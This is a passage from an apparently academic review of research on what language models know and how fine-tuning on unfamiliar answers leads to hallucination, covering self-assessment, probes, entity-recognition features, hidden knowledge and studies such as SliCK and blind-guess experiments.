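The boundary also differs between models. On TriviaQA, any two of the three models both knew about 82% of the questions that at least one of them knew. On Natural Questions, the figure was about 64%. A list of the questions one model knows is therefore only a rough guide to what another model knows, even one of similar size.

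### Asking the model to assess itself

All these counts need the right answer, so a model could not use them when a user asks a question. Self-assessment avoids that requirement, and Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried two forms of it in the Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and is then asked whether it is correct. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they could answer it.

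Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted, and P(True) worked on a range of tasks. P(IK) partly carried over to new kinds of task but was less well calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as it should, because the model could then find the answer there.

P(IK) is close to what the five-step argument requires, because it is available before the model answers. But the researchers had to train models on records of their successes and failures to obtain it. Their result doesn't establish that a base model already predicts its own performance, only that it can learn to. Still, the model must already have contained some information that the training could use.

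P(True) did less well than SliCK when Gekhman and colleagues compared them. They asked PaLM 2-S whether the correct answer to each question was true, and labelled the question Unknown if the probability the model gave to "true" fell below a threshold. When the two methods labelled the same share of questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of P(True)'s Unknown questions than SliCK's. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and Kadavath and colleagues had designed P(True) to assess answers that a model had proposed itself.

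### Signals inside the network

A model's internal state may carry information that never reaches its output. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found that the internal states of Meta's LLaMA models differed between genuine answers and fabricated ones. Researchers usually look for such differences with a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states labelled "right" or "wrong". Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers from errors on known questions. A probe trained with one style of prompt did almost as well on the others, with a difference of less than five percentage points.

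A probe that detects errors may have picked up only the model's uncertainty, and a model can be unsure of its answer, "Louisiana", without having stored the correct one, "Hubbard County". Detecting uncertainty would be enough for abstention, because a model doesn't need the right answer to say "I don't know". Timing is a bigger problem, because Simhi and colleagues read the internal state at the last token of the answer, when a model that replies directly has already made its mistake. The signal can prevent the mistake only if it is present by the end of the question.

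Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal that appears early enough. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then examined the model's internal state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

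For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. Some features, mostly in the middle layers of the network, responded almost exclusively to one group, and the best did so for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were active more often, as expected.

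To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost all of the questions. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers also strengthened ten randomly chosen features as a baseline. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the internal state they were added to, and the effects were weaker in two bigger models.

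The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. The base model therefore already distinguished names it could say something about from names it could not, and later training seems to have connected that distinction to refusals. This supports the first step of the argument fairly directly.

### A default refusal that can fail

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign that a user was asking an assistant, it continued with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

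Their analysis suggests that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text has the form of a conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities suppress it. With Michael Jordan, the suppression succeeds and the model answers "Basketball". With Batkin, little suppresses the default, so the model apologises. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

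The mechanism also explains an error the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to name. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study whose name was less familiar.

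These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it relies on a simplified replacement for the model. Some of their interventions also failed. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so their account is probably incomplete. It does agree with what Ferrando and colleagues found in other models using a different method.

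### Answers a model stores but does not produce

A model may also fail in the opposite way, by storing a fact that it does not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defined knowledge so that this could be measured. The model's knowledge of the answer to a question, K, is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score, using some score derived from the model. A model knows the fact perfectly if K equals 1.

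K depends on the choice of score. The researchers tried three scores that use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They compared these with a probe that reads the model's internal state. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. If the probe ranks answers better than all three output scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

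They tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. The probe gave the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models could often recognise an answer better than they could produce it.

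In one of their examples, Gemma had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The six candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Of the eight possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the model's output probabilities ranked the correct one higher in three, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe scored it above every wrong answer.

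For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though all 1,000 attempts had failed. SliCK, which uses 170 attempts, would almost certainly classify these questions as Unknown.

A method can rank answers correctly without showing when to abstain. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including both correct ones. P(True) would have accepted "BMW Group" at 0.98, the same score it gave "Volvo Buses". Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

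### Stored facts and usable facts

A probe requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used behaviour alone to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as "encoded" if, given the article's text up to the missing piece, the model can supply it either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. The model must be right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks, without writing any reasoning first.

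In Calderon and colleagues' test, a model knows a fact if it answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time without seeing the article the fact comes from. Two of the questions ask about the fact in the same direction as the article, and two ask about it in reverse, with two wordings for each direction. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The researchers tested 13 models on the four questions, with and without reasoning.

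GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Small models more often lacked the fact itself. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with a billion parameters, had failed to encode 85% of the facts.

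Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each question for 90% of facts, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one question for 34% of facts. The text before the missing piece may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The difference between obscure and popular facts is harder to explain this way, since the same definitions apply to both.

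Rewording a question made no significant difference to the overall results, while Simhi and colleagues produced errors by changing prompts. These findings are compatible because overall accuracy may stay the same while individual answers change. Simhi and colleagues also varied the instructions around the question, which can matter more than its wording.

### Where the tests disagree

Suppose a model gives the right answer under only one prompt. SliCK counts the fact as Known if that prompt is one of its ten. Calderon and colleagues would call the fact encoded but not known if the prompt were the original article. A user who words the question differently will probably get a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues' stricter definition is therefore more useful for predicting what users will see, while SliCK's looser one is better for judging whether a training answer is new to the model.

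SliCK can also mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. In the four-county example, the model gave every hamlet the same probabilities, from 0.4 for Hubbard down to 0.1 for Wadena. If the prompts don't change these probabilities, its greedy answer is always Hubbard. SliCK would then class every hamlet in Hubbard County as HighlyKnown, although the model knows nothing specific about any of them. If we treat each county as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 lowers Wadena's probability to about 0.03, but 160 attempts would still produce Wadena at least once more than 99% of the time. Hamlets in Wadena County would therefore count as WeaklyKnown, and no hamlet in any of the four counties would be Unknown.

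A test that requires six right answers out of six is harder to pass by luck. Under the same assumptions, only about 4% of the Hubbard hamlets would pass it. Another safeguard is to check whether the model also answers Hubbard for other hamlets. Neither SliCK nor the six-answer test includes that check, but choosing facts that are hard to guess, as *Inside-Out* does, reduces the problem.

In the question about Karpathy's papers, the name is familiar but the fact is missing. A test that counts right answers can classify such a question correctly because it checks for the fact, but a familiarity signal may not, because it responds to the name. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limitation, since they counted a player as known after two right answers, whatever else the model lacked. "Benedict" may be another such case. It is the name of a saint and many popes, so a model could treat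 it as familiar while having no information about the hamlet.

The boundary of what a model knows depends on how much it writes before answering, because it reaches some answers only by reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models answer with simple facts that they could hardly ever produce directly, even though the questions needed no chain of deductions. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, though some of the recovered answers may be inferences or educated guesses.

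Reasoning is not a safe way to check, however. *Thinking to Recall* also reports that when a model invents facts during its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason in the way that best helps recall. Reinforcement learning could improve this. A question that a model cannot answer today may therefore become answerable with more reasoning or better training, even if the model learns no new facts.

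### Could the model have checked?

There is good evidence that a model could have checked whether it knew the answer to a question about an unfamiliar person, film or place. The information is present in some base models before fine-tuning, it is available by the time the question ends, and changing it changes whether a chat model declines to answer. These results come from a few models and simple facts, but they are enough to start the argument.

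What a model could do still depends on its training. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the sentence about Batkin with a sport, it presumably had much the same information about the name as when it apologised to a user, but only in the second case was that information linked to declining. Fine-tuning can create this link, and the argument holds that training a model to copy answers to questions it doesn't know the answer to works against it.

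The claim is weaker for a missing fact about a familiar name. P(IK) suggests that a model can learn to predict success question by question, and probes can detect many errors, but neither result shows that an ordinary model has a reliable way to check whether it knows each fact. The available signals were misleading in both the confident errors in *HACK* and the mistake about Karpathy. Hidden knowledge complicates this further, because a model that answered only when it was likely to produce the right answer would rightly decline the Volvo B58 question, even though it had stored enough to recognise that answer.

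A signal of whether a model knows an answer can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its signal is right for 80% of the questions it can answer and 80% of those it can't. If it answers everything, it gives 50 false answers. If it answers only when the signal is positive, it gives 40 right answers and 10 false ones, and declines 10 questions it could have answered correctly. A model trained to answer every question gets no benefit from its signal, however accurate the signal is.

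## What fine-tuning copies when the answer is unfamiliar

The fourth step of the argument is that the act of answering carries over to new questions, although the individual facts do not. Only experiments can settle whether answering does carry over.

### Two training sets

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of one base model on the same 1,000 questions about places. The model knows half of the places, such as Paris, and both training sets give the correct answers for these. The other 500 are American hamlets the model knows nothing about. The first set pairs each hamlet with its true county, and the second pairs each with "I don't know". What will the two copies do when a user asks about a new hamlet?

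The first copy will name a county. If the 500 hamlets are spread evenly over 100 counties, a model that ignores the hamlet's name does best by giving each county a probability of 1%, which gives a loss of 4.6 on these questions. It then gives the same probabilities for the new hamlet, so even if that hamlet is in one of the 100 counties, the answer will be wrong 99% of the time, although every answer in the training set was true.

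The second copy will say "I don't know". The same reply fits all 500 hamlets, so the model can bring its loss close to zero by linking that reply to whatever internal signal marks a name as unfamiliar. The link works equally well for an unfamiliar hamlet outside the 500. The familiar pairs cannot explain the difference between the copies, because they are the same in both training sets.

This prediction could fail in two ways. The signal may be wrong, for example if a hamlet shares its name with a saint. The second copy could also memorise the 500 names it should decline, which would give an equally low training loss, and go back to guessing when given another unfamiliar name.

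### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran experiments very close to this one. They proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" for the training examples it cannot answer, and falls back on that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They define the guess as the distribution P that minimises

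Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training target for example i, and L is the loss. P has to be the same for every question. In SFT, the minimum is simply the frequency of each reply among the unfamiliar examples. It is Gao's average over hidden facts, in the extreme case where the question gives no clue to the answer.

The researchers ran most of the experiments on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and repeated some on Mistral 7B. To measure unfamiliarity, they prompted the base model with a few solved examples followed by the question. On TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, they called a question unfamiliar if the negative log-probability of the correct letter was above 0.36, which means the model gave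 that letter a probability below about 0.70.

The MMLU experiment used two training sets, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both sets, except that the unfamiliar questions in the second set had answers that were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards an even split between B and C. The second model still favoured A or D on familiar questions where those were correct, so it had not simply acquired a general bias towards B and C.

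For TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

- With the correct answer for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead, and still answered most familiar questions correctly.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity.

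The third model shows that seeing the phrase often does not teach a model when to use it. Random labels teach a model how often to abstain, regardless of what it knows, as would a demonstrator who forgets one county in ten. The second model learned to abstain according to what it knew, and it did so on questions outside its training set, so it had not merely memorised which questions to decline.

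The TriviaQA result is a looser test of the blind guess than the MMLU result. Kang and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed the frequencies in the training set. A guess that completely ignored the question might answer "Hubbard County" when asked who founded a company. Real models presumably take the kind of question into account and guess among answers that fit it.

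Their threshold for unfamiliarity is also generous. A TriviaQA question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 counted as unfamiliar, although SliCK would class it as known. The paper lists partial familiarity as a gap in its account. The comparison holds the questions fixed and changes the answers, so it shows that the unfamiliar answers control what a model falls back on, but not how often the model would have guessed if the developer had left those questions out of the fine-tuning data.

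### The same default under rewards

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess becomes the reply with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the score for abstaining. On a four-option question, a random guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3 but worse if it scores zero. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed at random under the first rule and abstained under the second. Both started from a model fine-tuned with supervised learning that already abstained on 40–50% of questions, so reinforcement learning had abstentions to score.

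Reward models have defaults too. The researchers trained them to judge whether an answer was correct, using two training sets. In both sets, half of the familiar examples were correct, but the unfamiliar examples were all correct in one set and all false in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, the reward model trained on the first set tended to accept answers and the one trained on the second tended to reject them, whether or not the answers were true.

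This matters for longer texts, where a developer cannot replace a whole biography with "I don't know" and often relies on a reward model to score the facts. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 105,000 biographies and 10,000 plots of books and films, using the first sentence of each subject's Wikipedia entry as the answer to copy. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using one of two reward models. The "standard" one was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which contain true statements about subjects that Llama does not know, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The "conservative" one was trained on texts by Llama itself, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores.

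Kang and colleagues reported the average share of true facts in each model's texts:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

At every level of familiarity, the conservative model produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so its improvement did not come only from writing less. For *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The conservative model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. One weakness is that the same automatic checker, FActScore, supplied both the reward models' labels and the final scores, so the training may have rewarded some of the checker's mistakes.

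### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

The blind guess resembles an older and broader claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with varied prompts but a uniform tone in the responses. Many of the answers they wrote themselves began by acknowledging the question.

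Human judges found LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. Adding only 30 sample conversations to its training data greatly improved LIMA's handling of dialogue. The data also included just 13 examples of partly or fully declining harmful requests, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Unlike most harmful requests, however, a question that a model cannot answer may not be recognisable from its wording.

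If the hypothesis is right, 1,000 confident answers would be enough to teach a model to sound confident, whatever it knows. But asking judges which response they prefer doesn't test whether the responses are accurate. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5% of new problems, compared with 14.7% for the LIMA-trained copy. Yet a GPT-4o judge preferred the LIMA-trained copy's responses 84% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy's less than 1% of the time.

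Raghavendra and colleagues' analysis of errors supports the part of the hypothesis about format. After about 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes, while their reasoning kept improving with thousands more. The results gave less support to the part about knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100 news events from after the end of pre-training, such as Miley Cyrus having the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The base model's score rose from 8 to 65 out of 100 on direct questions about the events, and from 12 to 37 on questions that needed one more step, such as who the singer's father is. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a new fact that it can partly use to answer other questions. Invented details about the events remained a major cause of errors, though models that had first practised multi-step questions made fewer of them.

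Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute lasted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format". They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. This makes "superficial" precise, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning added only style, because a program that small can still contain many facts. Identifying one of 3,100 counties takes about 11.6 bits, so 151 kilobytes could store the counties of roughly 100,000 hamlets, not counting the hamlets' names.

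### When training answers contradict the model

Fine-tuning carries over more than format. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that training sets with the same questions and layout but different answers produced models that differed in accuracy. They put multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law to four base models and recorded each model's answers. They then paired the questions a model got wrong with the correct answers in one training set, called "incompatible", and with the model's own wrong answers in another, called "self-aligning".

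The models trained on wrong answers did better on new questions than those trained on the incompatible set in 45 of 48 comparisons. Their average advantage was 5 points on questions from the same source, 10 on other questions in the same field and 7 on questions in other fields. Models trained on questions they had answered correctly did better still, scoring 11 to 15 points higher than those trained on the incompatible set. Ren and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by attaching instructions to what a model has stored, and that contradicting those stored answers does damage.

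Another possible reason is how the incompatible set was built. It contained only questions on which the model's first choice was wrong, so a model could lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice. This habit would lead it to give wrong answers to new questions that it could have answered correctly. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 29% on a separate set of history questions after incompatible training, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and 50% after self-aligning training. An ordinary training set mixes questions that a model gets right and wrong, so it would teach this habit much less strongly. In the study, a mixture of the two sets most often worked best.

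Ren and colleagues also added the necessary knowledge to each incompatible question, so that the model could find the answer in its prompt. This raised the average score across three models from 36% to 43%, which fits Goldberg's view that copying answers is harmless when the prompt contains the facts. Their self-aligning set does not cure hallucination, because it trains a model to state its own mistakes as answers and does not teach it to abstain.

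### Well-known and obscure facts

The unfamiliar examples so far have been ones the base model usually gets wrong. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found a similar effect with facts the model had seen but stored weakly. In an artificial setting where every fact had appeared in pre-training, fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the rarest.

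They then ruled out the answers as an explanation. From a public set of questions about people and companies, they took only those with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into two training sets by the fame of the subject. One set asked for the country of Chrysler, for instance, and the other for the country of a little-known company called Robinson. Both sets had the same kinds of question and the same three answers. The test questions all had other answers, so repeating the training answers could not help.

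Llama 2 7B answered 44.5% of these questions correctly after training on famous subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. It scored 20.1% when prompted without fine-tuning, so training on obscure subjects still improved accuracy overall. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most famous subjects in the test, but the one trained on famous subjects did better on less famous ones.

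To explain this, the researchers analysed a very small network that sees a token for the subject and a token for the kind of question. Its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the answer. "Edwin Wallock" points to whatever the network has stored about him, while "occupation" points only to common occupations such as actor. Each training example changes the attention in proportion to

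s_rel − p_rel

where s_rel measures how much the subject's stored information helps to predict the correct answer, and p_rel how much the kind of question does. For a famous person, the difference is usually positive, and training moves attention towards the subject. For an obscure one it can be negative, and training moves attention towards the question. The change applies to every subject in questions of that kind, because they all share the question token. A strongly stored fact survives a large loss of attention to the subject, but a weakly stored one gives way to a generic answer.

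Here the "form" that carries over is a way of processing the question, which can hide facts the model still stores. Ghosal and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the full Llama model, which attended less to subjects' names after training on obscure subjects. The lower test accuracy would also be expected if the model were giving generic answers, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the wrong answers were "actor".

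Later work supports the mechanism. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning. As the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data rose, the model's attention to people's names fell and it made more errors, including on other kinds of question. The damage was worst when every example of one kind was unknown, even if there were few such examples. That fits the small network, since no known example was left to draw attention back to the name. Adding a little known material late in training restored the attention and removed much of the damage.

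### What counts as the form of an answer

"Format" covers several features that might transfer separately. The evidence is best for the type of answer and for abstention. In the MMLU experiment, a model copied the exact proportions of the training answers to unfamiliar questions. In the TriviaQA experiment, "I don't know" carried over to new unfamiliar questions when the training labels depended on familiarity. Models in the mathematics experiments also learned layout from about 100 examples, but those experiments did not separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

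The evidence that models copy the length of answers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues filtered one of their sources, the Stack Exchange forums, by removing answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. A model trained on unfiltered answers scored half a point lower for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The filters changed length, tone and quality together, so we can't tell from a helpfulness score which of these the model copied.

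For biographies, the level of detail matters most. Kang and colleagues illustrate the effect they expect with Bridget Driscoll, an early victim of a motor accident. In their example, a model trained on a full account of her life falsely says that Edith Wilson married Lyndon Johnson, while a model trained on one bare sentence about Driscoll says only that Wilson was a former first lady. Their long-form experiments support this expectation, because the SFT model's texts kept about the same amount of detail as the subjects became more obscure, but became less accurate. However, those experiments compared SFT with reinforcement learning, not two supervised models that differed only in how much detail the unfamiliar examples contained, so the transfer of detail remains a well-supported conjecture.

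Gao's argument is mostly about tone of certainty, the feature with the least direct support. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that SFT changes how confidently a model responds but leaves its facts stored where they were. In Kang and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the training replies were either flat answers or complete abstentions. A direct test would fine-tune two models on the same plain answers to familiar questions. For unfamiliar questions, the first model's training answers would be hedged ("probably Hubbard County") and the second's would be plain ("Hubbard County"). If the blind guess includes tone, the first model should say "probably" about new hamlets but not about Paris.

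## Training on new facts: a learned habit or damaged memory

Training on unfamiliar answers can also make a model wrong about facts it used to get right. For example, a model that places Milan in Italy before fine-tuning places it in Greece after learning the locations of thousands of unfamiliar places, although the training data never mentioned Milan.

Behaviour cloning is one explanation for why a model can get facts it already knew wrong after training on new ones. On this account, training the model to name the countries of places it doesn't know teaches it to produce plausible answers without using its stored facts, and it then does the same for places it knows. Another explanation is interference: a network stores its facts in shared weights, so the changes that store a new fact can damage old ones. Better examples might correct a learned habit, but if the cause is interference, developers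 need a way to protect stored facts during training.

### Fifty passes over unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is, who a person married or which label publishes an artist's music. They varied the share of questions that SliCK had labelled Unknown, but kept the set size and the mix of fact types the same. No subject or answer from the training sets appeared in the test, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

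They trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by the end of which it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at the epoch when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and tenth. Ending training at that point is called early stopping.

Models trained on a larger share of Unknown examples had lower test accuracy at every stage, and the gap widened with longer training, up to about 14 points. But sets with more Unknown examples also had fewer Known ones, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown examples did better, by a margin proportional to the number deleted. So the Unknown examples in mixed sets did most of their harm after the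 first few epochs.

The delay matches the speed of learning. At its best epoch, a model reproduced most of the Known training answers but few of the Unknown ones. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the results from every epoch of every training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. For a training set that is half Unknown, it predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when the model has learned both kinds in full. Measured accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs, higher than predicted but with the same fall of about four points.

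The damage was greatest when the training set contained only Unknown examples. On test questions that SliCK had labelled HighlyKnown, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Long training alone did not cause this, since a model trained for 50 epochs on HighlyKnown examples still scored 98.4%. Training for 50 epochs on WeaklyKnown examples, which the model barely knew, did less damage, with accuracy on HighlyKnown questions at 73.5%.

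Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of fact absent from the training sets, such as who founded or owned something. The same formula fitted these results, with smaller coefficients of +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make answers about who founded a company less accurate. The researchers saw this as further support for the habit explanation, because the two kinds of question seem to share nothing except that the model must answer them.

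### Why a habit of answering is not enough

The fall in accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8% is hard to explain by a habit of answering. The models in this comparison were trained on data with no abstentions and answered every question from the start, so they could not have lost accuracy between the fifth and fiftieth epochs by answering more often.

The habit explanation therefore needs a stronger habit than the one in the fourth step of the argument, where only the act of answering carries over to new questions. The model must learn to guess instead of recalling. Ghosal and colleagues' small network can learn to do this when training on obscure subjects draws its attention away from the subject's name.

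Gekhman and colleagues did not try to separate guessing from memory loss. They note that when a model wrongly answers a previously known question, it may still store the fact or may have forgotten it. The transfer to new kinds of question does not show which explanation is right, because interference could also spread across kinds of fact if they share weights. Its effect would plausibly be weaker on the new kinds, which is consistent with the smaller coefficients.

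### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the habit explanation directly. They first reproduced the earlier result on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, by training it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and testing it on other HighlyKnown ones. Test accuracy peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the Unknown examples out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

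They then replaced the real unknown facts with invented ones, all answering the question "Which country is X located in?" Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country at random. The question, the range of answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, so under their understanding of the habit explanation, both should have caused the same damage.

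Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak when the model was trained on a million name-like places. With identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned, from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every case, so a failure to store the identifiers does not explain the smaller drop. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. A million name-like places still reduced accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers by about 4.

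To see whether the damage depended on how close the resemblance was, they made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of identifiers. They measured how similar each set was to real cities in the base model's internal state, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

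| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so training did not create them. The model's internal states also changed in line with the damage. During the first epoch, its representations of held-out place names drifted by about 5%, whether it was learning identifiers or name-like places. The drift then stopped for identifiers but continued to about 11% for name-like places.

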